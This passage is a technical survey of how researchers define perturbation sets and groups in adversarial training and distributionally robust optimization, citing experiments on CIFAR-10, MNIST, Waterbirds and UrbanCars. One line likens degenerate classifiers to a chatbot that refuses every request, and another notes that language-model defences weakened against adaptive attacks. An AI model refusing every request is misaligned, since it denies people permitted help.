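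The quality of the search determines which part of the set the model trains on. Mądry and colleagues trained a model on nominally the same perturbation set, with a large radius, but used the one-step fast gradient sign method instead of the multi-step search. This model learned to handle the peculiar images that the one-step method produces but had no resistance to the multi-step search.

The designer also picks the norm and the radius. Mądry and colleagues chose the max norm, which others had already studied as a natural option, and called better measures of visual similarity an important direction for future research. They set the radius at 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and at 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A useful radius for MNIST can't exceed 0.5, because beyond that an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. An earlier team had reported 70 percent accuracy at a radius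 of 0.7, which suggests only that its search for attacks was too weak to find the grey image.

On CIFAR-10, the trained model labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly and 45.8 percent under the strongest attack tried. Ordinary training of the same type of network reached 95.2 percent on unaltered images. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was at least 89 percent, but it dropped sharply when the attack slightly exceeded the training radius.

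Small networks trained against the strong search gave every image the same label, much as a chatbot might refuse every request. Ordinary training would have made the same networks accurate.

### Attacks from outside the set

Besides adding a little noise to each pixel, real attackers can recolour an image or bend it slightly, so that every part shifts by a small distance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained each CIFAR-10 model against one kind of attack and tested it on all of them. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly.

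| Trained against | Unaltered | Max norm | Euclidean norm | Spatial distortion | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Max norm | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| Euclidean norm | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| Spatial distortion | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

The model trained on the max norm keeps 49.0 percent accuracy there, but only 19.2 percent under the Euclidean norm and 4.8 percent under spatial distortion. Training on spatial distortion gives 53.9 percent accuracy against distortion and almost none against attacks under either norm. Some protection carries over to other attacks; for example, both norm-trained models resist recolouring fairly well.

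Geometry helps explain the gap between the norms, because neither set contains the other. The Euclidean limit in this test was 1, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an attacker could change a single number all the way from black to white, about 32 times what the max norm permits. Changing all 3,072 numbers by the full max-norm limit gives a Euclidean norm of about 1.74, which exceeds the Euclidean limit. Spatial distortion is even further from both sets, because shifting a detailed picture by one pixel changes many numbers by large amounts, even though a person would barely notice.

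An attacker who can use whichever of the four attacks works on a given image cuts the max-norm model's accuracy to 1.0 percent. The ordinary model's accuracy against the same attacker is 0.0 percent, so adversarial training helps very little in this case.

The size of the drop depends partly on the radius chosen for each attack, and a gentler distortion would have done less damage. Laidlaw and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment on larger photographs, where they used human judgements to make the attacks about equally noticeable. The max-norm model had 55.7 percent accuracy on the attack it was trained on, 3.7 percent under the Euclidean norm and 4.6 percent under spatial distortion. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had already objected to fixed sets because attackers adapt. They built a suite of attacks, four of them new,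 to test models on alterations absent from training, and they too found little protection.

### Images whose right answer has changed

A perturbation set can also include changes that it shouldn't. If a change turns a 3 into a 5, adversarial training still rewards the model for answering "3", so the model learns to ignore a real difference.

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives every image the same label. No alteration can change that label, so the classifier is perfectly robust by the usual measure. Another of their classifiers first rounds each pixel to black or white. This makes its label very hard to change with small alterations, but if someone draws a faint 4 over a 1, the rounded image is exactly the same as before.

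In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such images inside the sets researchers were using for MNIST. Their program took a digit, found a similar-looking digit of another class, and rotated and shifted that second digit to line up with the first. It then changed the first digit to look as much like the second as the norm limit allowed. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

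They then asked 40 people to label the results, mixed in with ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of people agreed on a new label. People agreed almost unanimously on the ordinary digits, so the task itself wasn't confusing. With a max-norm radius of 0.3, the program changed the human label in 21 percent of cases. At 0.4, it succeeded in 37 percent and the handmade alterations in 88 percent.

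One test used a model whose designers had proved that it would keep the original label on at least 87 percent of test digits under any change within a max-norm radius of 0.4. On the 100 images from the program, the model's answer matched the original label 96 percent of the time, in line with the proof, but it matched the human label only 63 percent of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human label 12 percent of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered images for which the original label was now wrong.

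Other models showed the same pattern. On successful alterations that changed only a few pixels, an ordinary model agreed with people 80 percent of the time, while one built to withstand such changes agreed 38 percent of the time. The max-norm results come from smaller samples. At a radius of 0.3 there were only 21 images, and even the ordinary model agreed with people on only 33 percent of them, while the model trained by Mądry's method agreed on none.

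Choosing a smaller radius reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained with a radius below 0.1 were already worse on these images than an ordinary model. Standard test scores don't reveal the damage because the MNIST collection contains only neat, centred digits. Among these, the number of bright pixels, which small changes hardly affect, is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. A model can rely on that clue and do well on the test, although brightness has almost nothing to do with what makes an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models' labels match people's more often, though models trained with a large radius still did worse than an ordinary model.

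A better distance might fix this if it always put two images with the same label closer together than two images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, which is what the designer wanted the distance for. With such a distance, you could classify any new image without error by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and picking the nearest.

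That result rules out a perfect distance. A designer who wants to include only changes that people can't see doesn't need one nearly that good, because invisible changes are a small part of the changes that preserve a label. But the set then leaves out every visible change, including many that an attacker would use.

### The dispute over threat models

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only within a norm limit. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the alteration to be undetectable, and couldn't find a compelling case.

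Attackers often don't need to keep their changes small. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch. Malware writers can change their code however they like, provided it still does its job. Many papers mentioned an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind also blows them over.

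Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that robustness to small changes was worth the lost accuracy. A stop-sign classifier that handles tiny alterations better but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs may leave passengers less safe. In the CIFAR-10 table, max-norm training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 8 points.

Carlini and colleagues replied in part to this criticism a year later. Ian Goodfellow, who helped invent the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote both papers. Carlini and colleagues agree that norm limits are "highly limited" as a description of real threats. But they argue that nobody can test a defence unless its designers state a threat model, covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, the defence is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for instance by replacing the whole image.

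Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than their designers had reported. A precise uncertainty set at least let critics prove this. Carlini and colleagues also defend the norm limits as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails when an attacker may make only tiny changes will almost certainly fail when the attacker may do more.

As an argument about *testing*, this is hard to dispute at small radii, where the altered images still show the same thing.

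It is a weaker argument for *training* on norm limits, because the MNIST experiments show that such training can make a model worse at telling digits apart. A stated threat model can also be a poor one. Under the rules Carlini and colleagues propose, an attack from outside the stated set is useful research but doesn't count as breaking the defence, so a designer can make a defence harder to break by claiming that it resists fewer attacks.

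### Training on several attacks at once

The most direct fix is to add the missing attacks to training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on all four attacks in their table and compared ways of combining them. Minimizing the *average* loss over the four gives a model with 39.9 percent accuracy under the max norm but only 20.3 percent under spatial distortion. Minimizing the *largest* loss raises accuracy under distortion to 40.0 percent and lowers accuracy under the max norm to 25.7 percent.

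The third column of the next table gives the percentage of images that a model labels correctly under all four attacks. The last column gives its accuracy under a fifth attack, which Laidlaw and colleagues designed to exploit the limits of human vision.

| Training | Unaltered | All four attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm only | 86.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
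| Four attacks, largest loss | 84.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual distance, model's own network | 82.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual distance, separate network | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The researcher who lists the attacks used in training still chooses the uncertainty set. Adding attacks to the list helps against those attacks, but the fifth attack defeats the model almost completely. Training time also grows with each addition, so Laidlaw and colleagues could train the average and largest-loss versions only on the small CIFAR-10 images.

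### Letting human vision set the limit

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a set containing every alteration that people can't see. They approximated it with a *perceptual distance*, which measures how differently a neural network's internal units respond to the original image and the altered one. Images that look alike to people tend to produce similar responses.

To check this, they showed paid online workers pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers. Across different attacks and strengths, the average perceptual distance, as measured with a network called AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

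Models trained with this distance did best against the four attacks combined, though they had not trained on any of them. The improvement was bigger on the larger photographs, where the models reached 32.5 percent accuracy under all five attacks tested, compared with 12.3 percent for the best alternative. But training with the AlexNet version lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by more than 20 points, and the perceptual attack still cut that model's accuracy to 9.8 percent.

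The perceptual set also already contained much of what the test used, as Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every photograph vulnerable to a Euclidean or spatial attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of a larger, better-shaped set than for protection against attacks from outside the set.

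Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, question whether the perceptual distance was responsible. A network trained to recognise objects responds mainly to the object, so changes to the background look small to it, and the search will tend to alter backgrounds. They replaced the perceptual distance with the plain Euclidean norm but kept another feature of the method, a penalty in place of a fixed limit. The search maximizes

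loss − λ × size of the alteration

which has the same form as the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, with λ as the price of straying. Average accuracy on attacks absent from training was 5.9 points higher on CIFAR-10 than with the best earlier methods, and 3.2 points higher on larger photographs. They adjusted the competing methods to have similar accuracy on unaltered images, which makes the comparison fairer. If they are right, the way the method handles the edge of the set matters more than a faithful model of human vision.

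When a perceptual distance defines the set, a neural network determines the set's shape, and the evidence for that shape comes from people's one-second glances at images. The researcher still chooses the network and the radius, and has also decided that only invisible changes count, so the set still excludes covering a stop sign with a bag.

### Learning the set from examples

Some alterations, such as fog or a change in lighting, are easy to photograph but hard to describe with a formula. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn the perturbation set from pairs of images, one normal and one altered. They train a generator *g* that turns an image *x* and a short list of numbers *z* into an altered image *g*(*z*, *x*). The set contains everything the generator can produce when the norm of *z* is at most some radius. A good set should include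 a close match for each real alteration in the data, and sampling from it should be likely to produce real alterations. Wong and Kolter prove that their type of generator meets both conditions if it is trained well enough.

For CIFAR-10 they chose 12 kinds of corruption, including blur and bad weather, at the highest available severity. They set three radii to cover 25, 50 and 75 percent of the examples as the generator encodes them. At the middle radius, a model trained adversarially on the learned set had 66.1 percent accuracy under the worst alteration in the set. Training directly on the corrupted images gave 37.2 percent, and ordinary training gave 17.8 percent.

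This comparison favours the learned set, because the attack in the test comes from the same generator as the training images. A better sign is the model's 89.9 percent accuracy on three corruptions missing from the data, compared with 85.0 percent for direct training. However, each belonged to a family already in the data (weather, blur or digital damage). The proof doesn't extend to alterations that nobody photographed. Whoever collects the pairs now chooses the set, while Wong and Kolter picked the 12 corruptions and the percentages.

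### Bounds for attacks nobody listed

Dai and colleagues ask what a designer can guarantee if the attacker can make a larger set of changes than the model was trained against. They split a model into one part that turns an image into a list of features and another that turns the features into a label. For each image, they take the largest distance between the features of any two versions the attacker could produce. They call the average of this distance over all images the *variation*.

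Suppose that moving the features by one unit can change the loss by at most *K*. Then the attacker's extra options can raise the average loss by at most

*K* × variation over the attacker's set

because the worst image in the larger set is never further than that, in features, from one that the model met in training. If *K* is 2 and the variation is 0.3, the loss can rise by at most 0.6.

The designer can't calculate the variation over a set that nobody has described. Dai and colleagues therefore assume a rule that links it to the variation over the training set, which the designer can measure. They penalize this measured variation during training. Combining this penalty with the perceptual distance gave the best results at the time on a mixture of attacks.

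The bound requires the designer to assume that unforeseen attacks move the features in roughly the way the known ones do. If an attack violates this assumption, the permitted increase in loss may be infinite. The penalty also carries the risk that Jacobsen and colleagues described. Features that never change have zero variation, and a model that uses only those features gives every image the same label.

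### Cleaning the image first

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tried to defend a classifier without relying on a list of attacks. Their method adds random noise to each incoming image to mask small alterations, removes the noise with an image-generating model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They compared it with the CIFAR-10 figures of Laidlaw and colleagues. On a sample of 512 images, they reported that their method was 70.0 percent accurate under the max norm, 70.9 percent under the Euclidean norm and 55.0 percent under spatial distortion.

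The amount of noise has to be chosen, as the radius was. Too little noise leaves the alteration in place, and too much destroys the picture. The best setting differed between attacks, and was twice as high for spatial distortion as for changes limited by the max norm. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle changes of colour. Researchers later attacked this type of defence with stronger searches and measured much lower accuracy.

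### Progress inside the standard set

Accuracy within the original max-norm box has improved slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 74 percent on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8, compared with 46 percent for Mądry and colleagues against a weaker attack. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent. From a small study, they estimated that people would also level off near 90 percent, because some of the attacked images no longer show what their labels say, even at a radius that researchers had treated as safe for years.

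Developers now train language models adversarially too. In 2025, researchers found that defences that had done well against fixed lists of attacks did considerably worse when testers adapted their attacks to each defence.

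## 2016 onward: protecting groups that the designer has named

Adversarial training deals with changes to single images, but a classifier can also fail because the mix of images changes. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that DRO over a ball of distributions around the training data may not protect against this in classification, because it tends to produce the classifier that already fits the training data best.

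### Why a ball around the data changes so little

Suppose two models sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and 5 percent of the photographs show a waterbird on land. Model A gets all of those wrong and everything else right, while model B gets 8 percent wrong in every kind of photograph. (The figures are invented.) A makes fewer errors overall, but it is useless for photographs of waterbirds on land.

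The worst distribution in the ball gives extra probability to whichever photographs the model gets wrong. Every error counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, so it makes no difference which photographs those are. Suppose the ball limits the chi-squared distance, which is the average squared relative change in the photographs' probabilities. A model with error rate *p* then has a worst-case error rate of

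*p* + √( *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*) )

up to a maximum of 1, where *r* is the radius. With a radius of 1, this comes to 27 percent for A and 35 percent for B, so A still wins. At a radius of 19 or more, both models reach 100 percent and the method can't tell them apart. At no radius does B win. Hu and colleagues prove the same kind of result for a broad family of distances.

Developers can't train on error counts directly, because a small adjustment to a model usually leaves the count unchanged. They use a smoother loss instead, but this doesn't fix the method's problem. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the method can still produce the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and two classes, it amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. The result depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. When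 losses vary in size, as they do when a shop orders stock, optimizing for the worst case in a ball around the data can change the decision.

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to letting the worst case raise the probability of each photograph separately. They propose that the designer sort the training data into groups and assume that only the groups' shares will change. A shift toward waterbirds on land then adds weight to every photograph of that kind, including those the model gets right. If the shares can change without limit, A's worst-case error is 100 percent and B's is 8 percent, so B now ranks ahead of A.

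The designer has to supply the groups. Hu and colleagues say the groups should come from a user's knowledge of likely shifts, and suggest grouping by label, by subcategory, or by the time and place of collection. They compared the methods 12 times on eight datasets. Training with groups gave the lowest worst-case error in 11 comparisons and tied with ordinary training in the other. In a letter-recognition task, it cut the worst-case error from 36.6 to 22.5 percent but raised error on the original mix from 14.3 to 19.3 percent. The plain ball cut the worst-case error only to 34.7 percent. All these tests used the same groups as the training, so they don't show what happens when the designer leaves one out.

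### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed group DRO for large neural networks. They made the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The four groups are the combinations of bird type and background.

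The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the four groups. The average loss under a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst group, so the objective reduces to

min over θ of [ max over groups *g* of ( average loss on *g* ) ]

Training repeats four steps:

1. The computer picks a group at random and draws a training image from it.
2. It calculates the model's loss on that image and multiplies the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size.
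3. It divides all the weights by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
4. It updates the model to reduce the loss on the image, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose the four groups start with equal weights, η is 0.1, and an image from one group has a loss of 2. That group's weight rises from 25 to 28.9 percent, and each of the others falls to 23.7 percent. Groups with high losses gain weight fastest, so training gradually concentrates on them. Hu and colleagues' objection no longer applies, because a group's weight applies to all of its images.

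Every training image needs a group label as well as the correct answer. Developers also use group labels on held-out data to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. The finished model doesn't need group labels for new images.

At first, group DRO often did little. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, so no group has a high training loss for the algorithm to reduce. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, models had to recognize blond hair, and ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1 percent accuracy on the worst group, blond men. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by stopping training early or penalizing large parameters, which kept the network from fitting every image. With ordinary training and group DRO both tuned, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8 to 88.9 percent on CelebA and from 63.7 to 91.4 percent on Waterbirds.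 Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0 to 93.5 percent.

A simpler method gives small groups a fixed extra weight. It did nearly as well as group DRO on the images, but on a language task it scored 64.8 percent on the worst group, compared with 66.4 for ordinary training and 77.7 for group DRO. Small groups aren't always the hardest, and fixed weights can't adjust when they aren't.

Sagawa and colleagues chose the groups from prior knowledge of which cues mislead models. That knowledge depends on a view of what the model is for. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that someone sorting the same pictures by habitat would treat the background as the relevant feature and the bird as the distraction.

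### UrbanCars: one cue named, another missed

Waterbirds has a single misleading cue, and its makers knew what it was. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two misleading cues: the background and an object on the right of the image. The model has to classify the car in the centre as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Backgrounds include alleys and forest roads, and the objects include fire plugs and cows.

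In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95 percent of the time, independently of each other. Both cues match in 90.25 percent of images, only one matches in 9.5 percent, and neither matches in 0.25 percent. The table shows each model's accuracy on this usual mix and how many points it loses when cues don't match the car.

| Training | Accuracy on usual mix | Loss when background misleads | Loss when object misleads | Loss when both mislead |
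|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

When only backgrounds are labelled, group DRO nearly removes the harm from misleading backgrounds but more than doubles the loss from misleading objects, from 11.2 to 26.9 points. Labelling only the objects has the reverse effect.

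This happens because of how the dataset is designed. With background labels, the designer has four groups, one for each combination of car and background, and within each group the object still matches the car 95 percent of the time. A model that used only the object would therefore be 95 percent accurate on *every* named group. Group DRO's objective penalizes reliance on the background but does not discourage a switch to the object.

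The same thing happened with methods other than group DRO. Li and colleagues tried three that use background labels, and in all of them the loss from misleading objects grew, to between 13.6 and 36.4 points.

A partial list of groups can still be better than none. When both cues mislead, ordinary training is right 28.4 percent of the time and group DRO with background labels 39.5 percent, so a developer who cares only about the worst group would choose the partial list. But that choice lowers accuracy from 86.4 to 69.1 percent when country objects appear beside urban cars, so a developer who expects many such cases would not make it.

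The complete list also has a drawback. With both cues labelled, accuracy when only the background misleads is 80.7 percent, slightly below the 82.3 percent from ordinary training. The loss in the table shrinks only because accuracy on the usual mix has fallen by 6 points. The large gain is in cases where both cues mislead, where accuracy is 75.2 percent.

Adding cues also leaves fewer images in each group. Two cues with two values each, combined with two types of car, give eight groups. A third cue of the same strength would give 16, and all three cues would be misleading in only one in 8,000 images.

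Real datasets contain cues that nobody has thought to label. Li and colleagues found one in ImageNet, the most popular collection for testing image classifiers. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark across the middle. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. Every other model they tested also lost accuracy, including models trained on billions of images from the web. Although researchers had used ImageNet for years, a designer listing its misleading cues would probably have missed this one.

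Li and colleagues' own remedy is to train on images with the cues swapped, using a separate final layer for each kind of swap. On UrbanCars this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The developer must know which kinds of cue to swap but doesn't have to label each image.

### Every group above a minimum size

Some services have no group labels. A speech recogniser may work badly for people with a certain accent, but its developer usually doesn't record users' accents. People who get poor results may also leave, so the next version trains on even fewer of them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed protecting every group that makes up at least some share α of the users, so that the designer chooses only α and doesn't have to name the groups.

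They showed that a chi-squared ball around the data contains all such groups if its radius is (1/α − 1)². For shares up to one half, the argument goes as follows:

1. No request can be more than 1/α times as common within the group as among all users. Otherwise the group alone would make more of those requests than everyone together.
2. The ratio of the two frequencies is therefore between 0 and 1/α, so it differs from 1 by at most 1/α − 1.
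3. The chi-squared distance is the average square of that difference, so it is at most (1/α − 1)².

A radius of 81 covers every group that makes up a tenth of the users, but it is larger than necessary. Because the ratio averages 1, a radius of 1/α − 1, or 9 in this case, is enough.

Searching such a ball directly would be awkward. John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong found a formula for its worst average loss that a computer can minimize during ordinary training:

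min over *t* of [ *C* × √( average of max(loss − *t*, 0)² ) + *t* ]

The constant *C* grows with the radius. Cases with losses below the best threshold *t* contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds *t*. Their *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) bounds the error from calculating such a worst case on a limited sample.

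Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on autocomplete systems for tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They had 1,000 paid workers retype tweets with one of the systems and say whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. For African-American English, the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay rose from 70 to 85 percent. Results for Standard-American English fell slightly.

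But a guarantee for every group above a minimum size also covers strange groups, such as all the photographs a model gets wrong. In the example of the two bird models, if the minimum share is 5 percent, the 8 percent of photographs that Model B gets wrong are a large enough group, and B's error rate on that group is 100 percent. Model A's errors also form a large enough group, so the models tie, although B treats every recognisable kind of photograph about equally well.

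The method is more informative when losses vary in size, as they do in the autocomplete test. But Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions, because the groups it ends up protecting may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

Mislabelled data cause a related problem. If 5 percent of the photographs are mislabelled, a perfect model has high losses on exactly those, and there are enough of them to count as a minority, so training pushes the model toward the wrong answers. Classical robust statistics would discard such cases as outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method can both protect unknown minorities and resist bad data. Even the standard benchmark, Waterbirds, contains bad labels. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) note in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity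 Sets* that it labels three species of landbird as waterbirds.

### Groups inferred from a model's errors

Another way to avoid naming groups is to train a model briefly, see where it goes wrong, and treat those cases as the group at risk. JTT ("just train twice") then trains again with extra weight on the images the first model got wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced EIIL, which splits the data so that the relationship between the first model's cues and the correct labels differs as much as possible between the parts. Li and colleagues tried both methods on UrbanCars.

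| Method | Rounds of first training | Loss when background misleads | Loss when object misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| JTT | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

Training the first model for one extra round reverses which cue the method protects against. After one round, the model's answers matched the background in 82.6 percent of test images and the object in only 60.6 percent, so its errors were mostly images with misleading backgrounds. After two rounds, its answers matched each cue about 71 percent of the time, and the errors pointed more toward the object. The developer in effect chooses a group, without naming it, by deciding when to stop training the first model.

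Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, compared six methods that train without group labels. On UrbanCars, all six beat group DRO, with worst-group accuracy between 76.5 and 83.5 percent, compared with 73.1 for group DRO and 18.7 for ordinary training. Five of the six still used group labels to choose the final version of the model, but one that used none scored 82.1.

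JTT scored 79.5 percent here, far better than in Li and colleagues' experiment, where it was right at most 55.8 percent of the time when both cues were misleading. Li and colleagues tried only one or two rounds of initial training, so tuning may explain much of the difference.

The method without any group labels starts from a fully trained model. In each class, it takes equal numbers of images with the highest and lowest losses, then retrains only the model's last layer on them. Ghaznavi and colleagues also tested it on images with one labelled cue and one unlabelled cue, colour, where it did better than a method that used the available labels. When colour matched the correct answer in 95 percent of training images, the label-based method scored about 35 points lower with labels for one cue than with labels for both. If a designer suspects that the list of groups is incomplete, the model's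 errors can therefore be a better guide than the list.

They can't always be a guide. Suppose a bird's shape and the background each match the label in 80 percent of photographs, and the photographs come in equal numbers from two places. In one scenario, the shape matches 80 percent of the time in both places, while the background matches 70 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other, so the shape is the stable cue. In another scenario, these figures are swapped and the background is the stable cue. If the two cues are independent within each place and label, the pooled photographs are statistically identical in both scenarios, so no algorithm that receives only the pool can determine which cue will stay reliable in other places.

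*ZIN* (2022) proves the impossibility with an example of this kind, and shows that an algorithm can find the stable cue when given the source of each data point. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) extends the result to data structured as networks, such as molecules. On such data, two methods designed to infer the missing sources did worse than ordinary training.

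Methods that infer groups succeed when an added assumption holds. EIIL works best when its first model relies only on the misleading cue. If the model uses a mixture of good and bad cues, the split may still help, as it did on Waterbirds, but the guarantee no longer applies. Ghaznavi and colleagues say that their results are consistent with the impossibility proof, because their method targets whatever cues a trained model relies on. On three image datasets with misleading cues, the share of minority images differed between the inferred parts by an average of 28.7 percentage points. They also found that the method barely separated the groups for the rarer class in a collection of online comments, where the groups differ in other ways and the difference was 0.8 points.

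A developer can supply the missing information by keeping data sources separate. Invariant risk minimization, a method from 2019, looks for features that relate to the answer in the same way in every source. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* on text with planted cues whose strength differed between two sources. When they reversed the cues, the method beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse than ordinary training.

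Nobody had to label the cues, but the researchers had built the two sources so that the cues varied between them. Earlier researchers who simply used different genres of text as their sources found little benefit. The designer names sources instead of groups, and the method does not detect a cue that is equally strong in every source.

### Every group that a simple rule can pick out

A designer who knows which attributes matter may still miss their combinations. Suppose a lender approves all older women and younger men, and no one else. If the four combinations of age and sex are equally common, it approves half of the women, half of the men and half of each age group, so checking each attribute separately reveals no disparity. In 2017, Michael Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering and proposed enforcing fairness for every subgroup that a rule from a chosen class can define.

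Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a related guarantee, *multicalibration*, in the same year. It applies to a system that predicts probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. In every group in the chosen class, about 70 percent of the people who received a prediction of 70 percent should repay, and the same must hold for every other prediction.

To achieve this, a computer searches the class for a group where predictions and outcomes disagree, shifts those predictions by the size of the gap, and searches again. Suppose it corrects only gaps of at least 5 points that affect at least 1 percent of people. Each correction then reduces the average squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025. The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so the process ends after at most 40,000 corrections, however many groups the class contains. (This ignores sampling error.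 A larger class needs more data, and searching it can be very slow.)

The class can therefore hold far more groups than anyone could list by hand. But the designer still decides which attributes the rules may use and how complicated the rules may be. If a lender's records have no entry for dialect, no rule can pick out speakers of a dialect unless other entries reveal it. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this objection because attributes that cover the hidden groups are hard to define in the services they had in mind. In UrbanCars, a class of rules based on car type and background would contain the four groups that failed, but none of its rules would separate images with fire plugs from images with cows.

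Rules that can use anything in the image would include the object. But a class that contains every possible group also includes "the borrowers who will default", and no predictor could satisfy the guarantee for that group without knowing each outcome in advance. The designer must therefore limit the class for the guarantee to be useful, and that limit also determines who goes unprotected.

### What a correct list of groups still misses

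Even a complete list of groups does not account for changes within a group. Group DRO assumes that a small group's few training examples represent the members in the test data. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where blond men are the recognised group at risk. They trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8 percent, compared with 89.3 percent on the original data.

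They responded with an uncertainty set on two levels. It contains every mixture of the named groups, as before, but each group's own distribution can also move within a radius of its training data. They set the radius for group *g* at

ε / √*n*

where *n* is the number of training examples in the group and the developer chooses ε. A group 100 times smaller than another therefore gets a radius ten times as large. Training combines group DRO with a form of adversarial training. Before each update of the weights, the computer shifts the network's internal description of an image in the direction that raises the loss, up to the group's radius.

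The method scored 72.1 percent on blond men with glasses, more than 12 points above group DRO but 18 points below its own result on the original data. In a milder test, where the waterbirds on land were ducks and similar species in training but seabirds in evaluation, the method scored 93.7 percent and group DRO scored 91.7 percent.

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, used a similar set to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Their six groups combined race with income. Education levels were equally common in the training data but had their natural proportions in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 8 percent with ordinary training, 56 with group DRO and 61 with the two-level set. The last two figures varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, so the gap between them is weak evidence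 on its own. The gap was wider when the researchers varied the share of highly educated people from 10 to 90 percent, with group DRO at 40 to 45 percent and their method at 60 to 63. In the main test, training with a ball around the whole dataset, without groups, gave 3 percent, below ordinary training.

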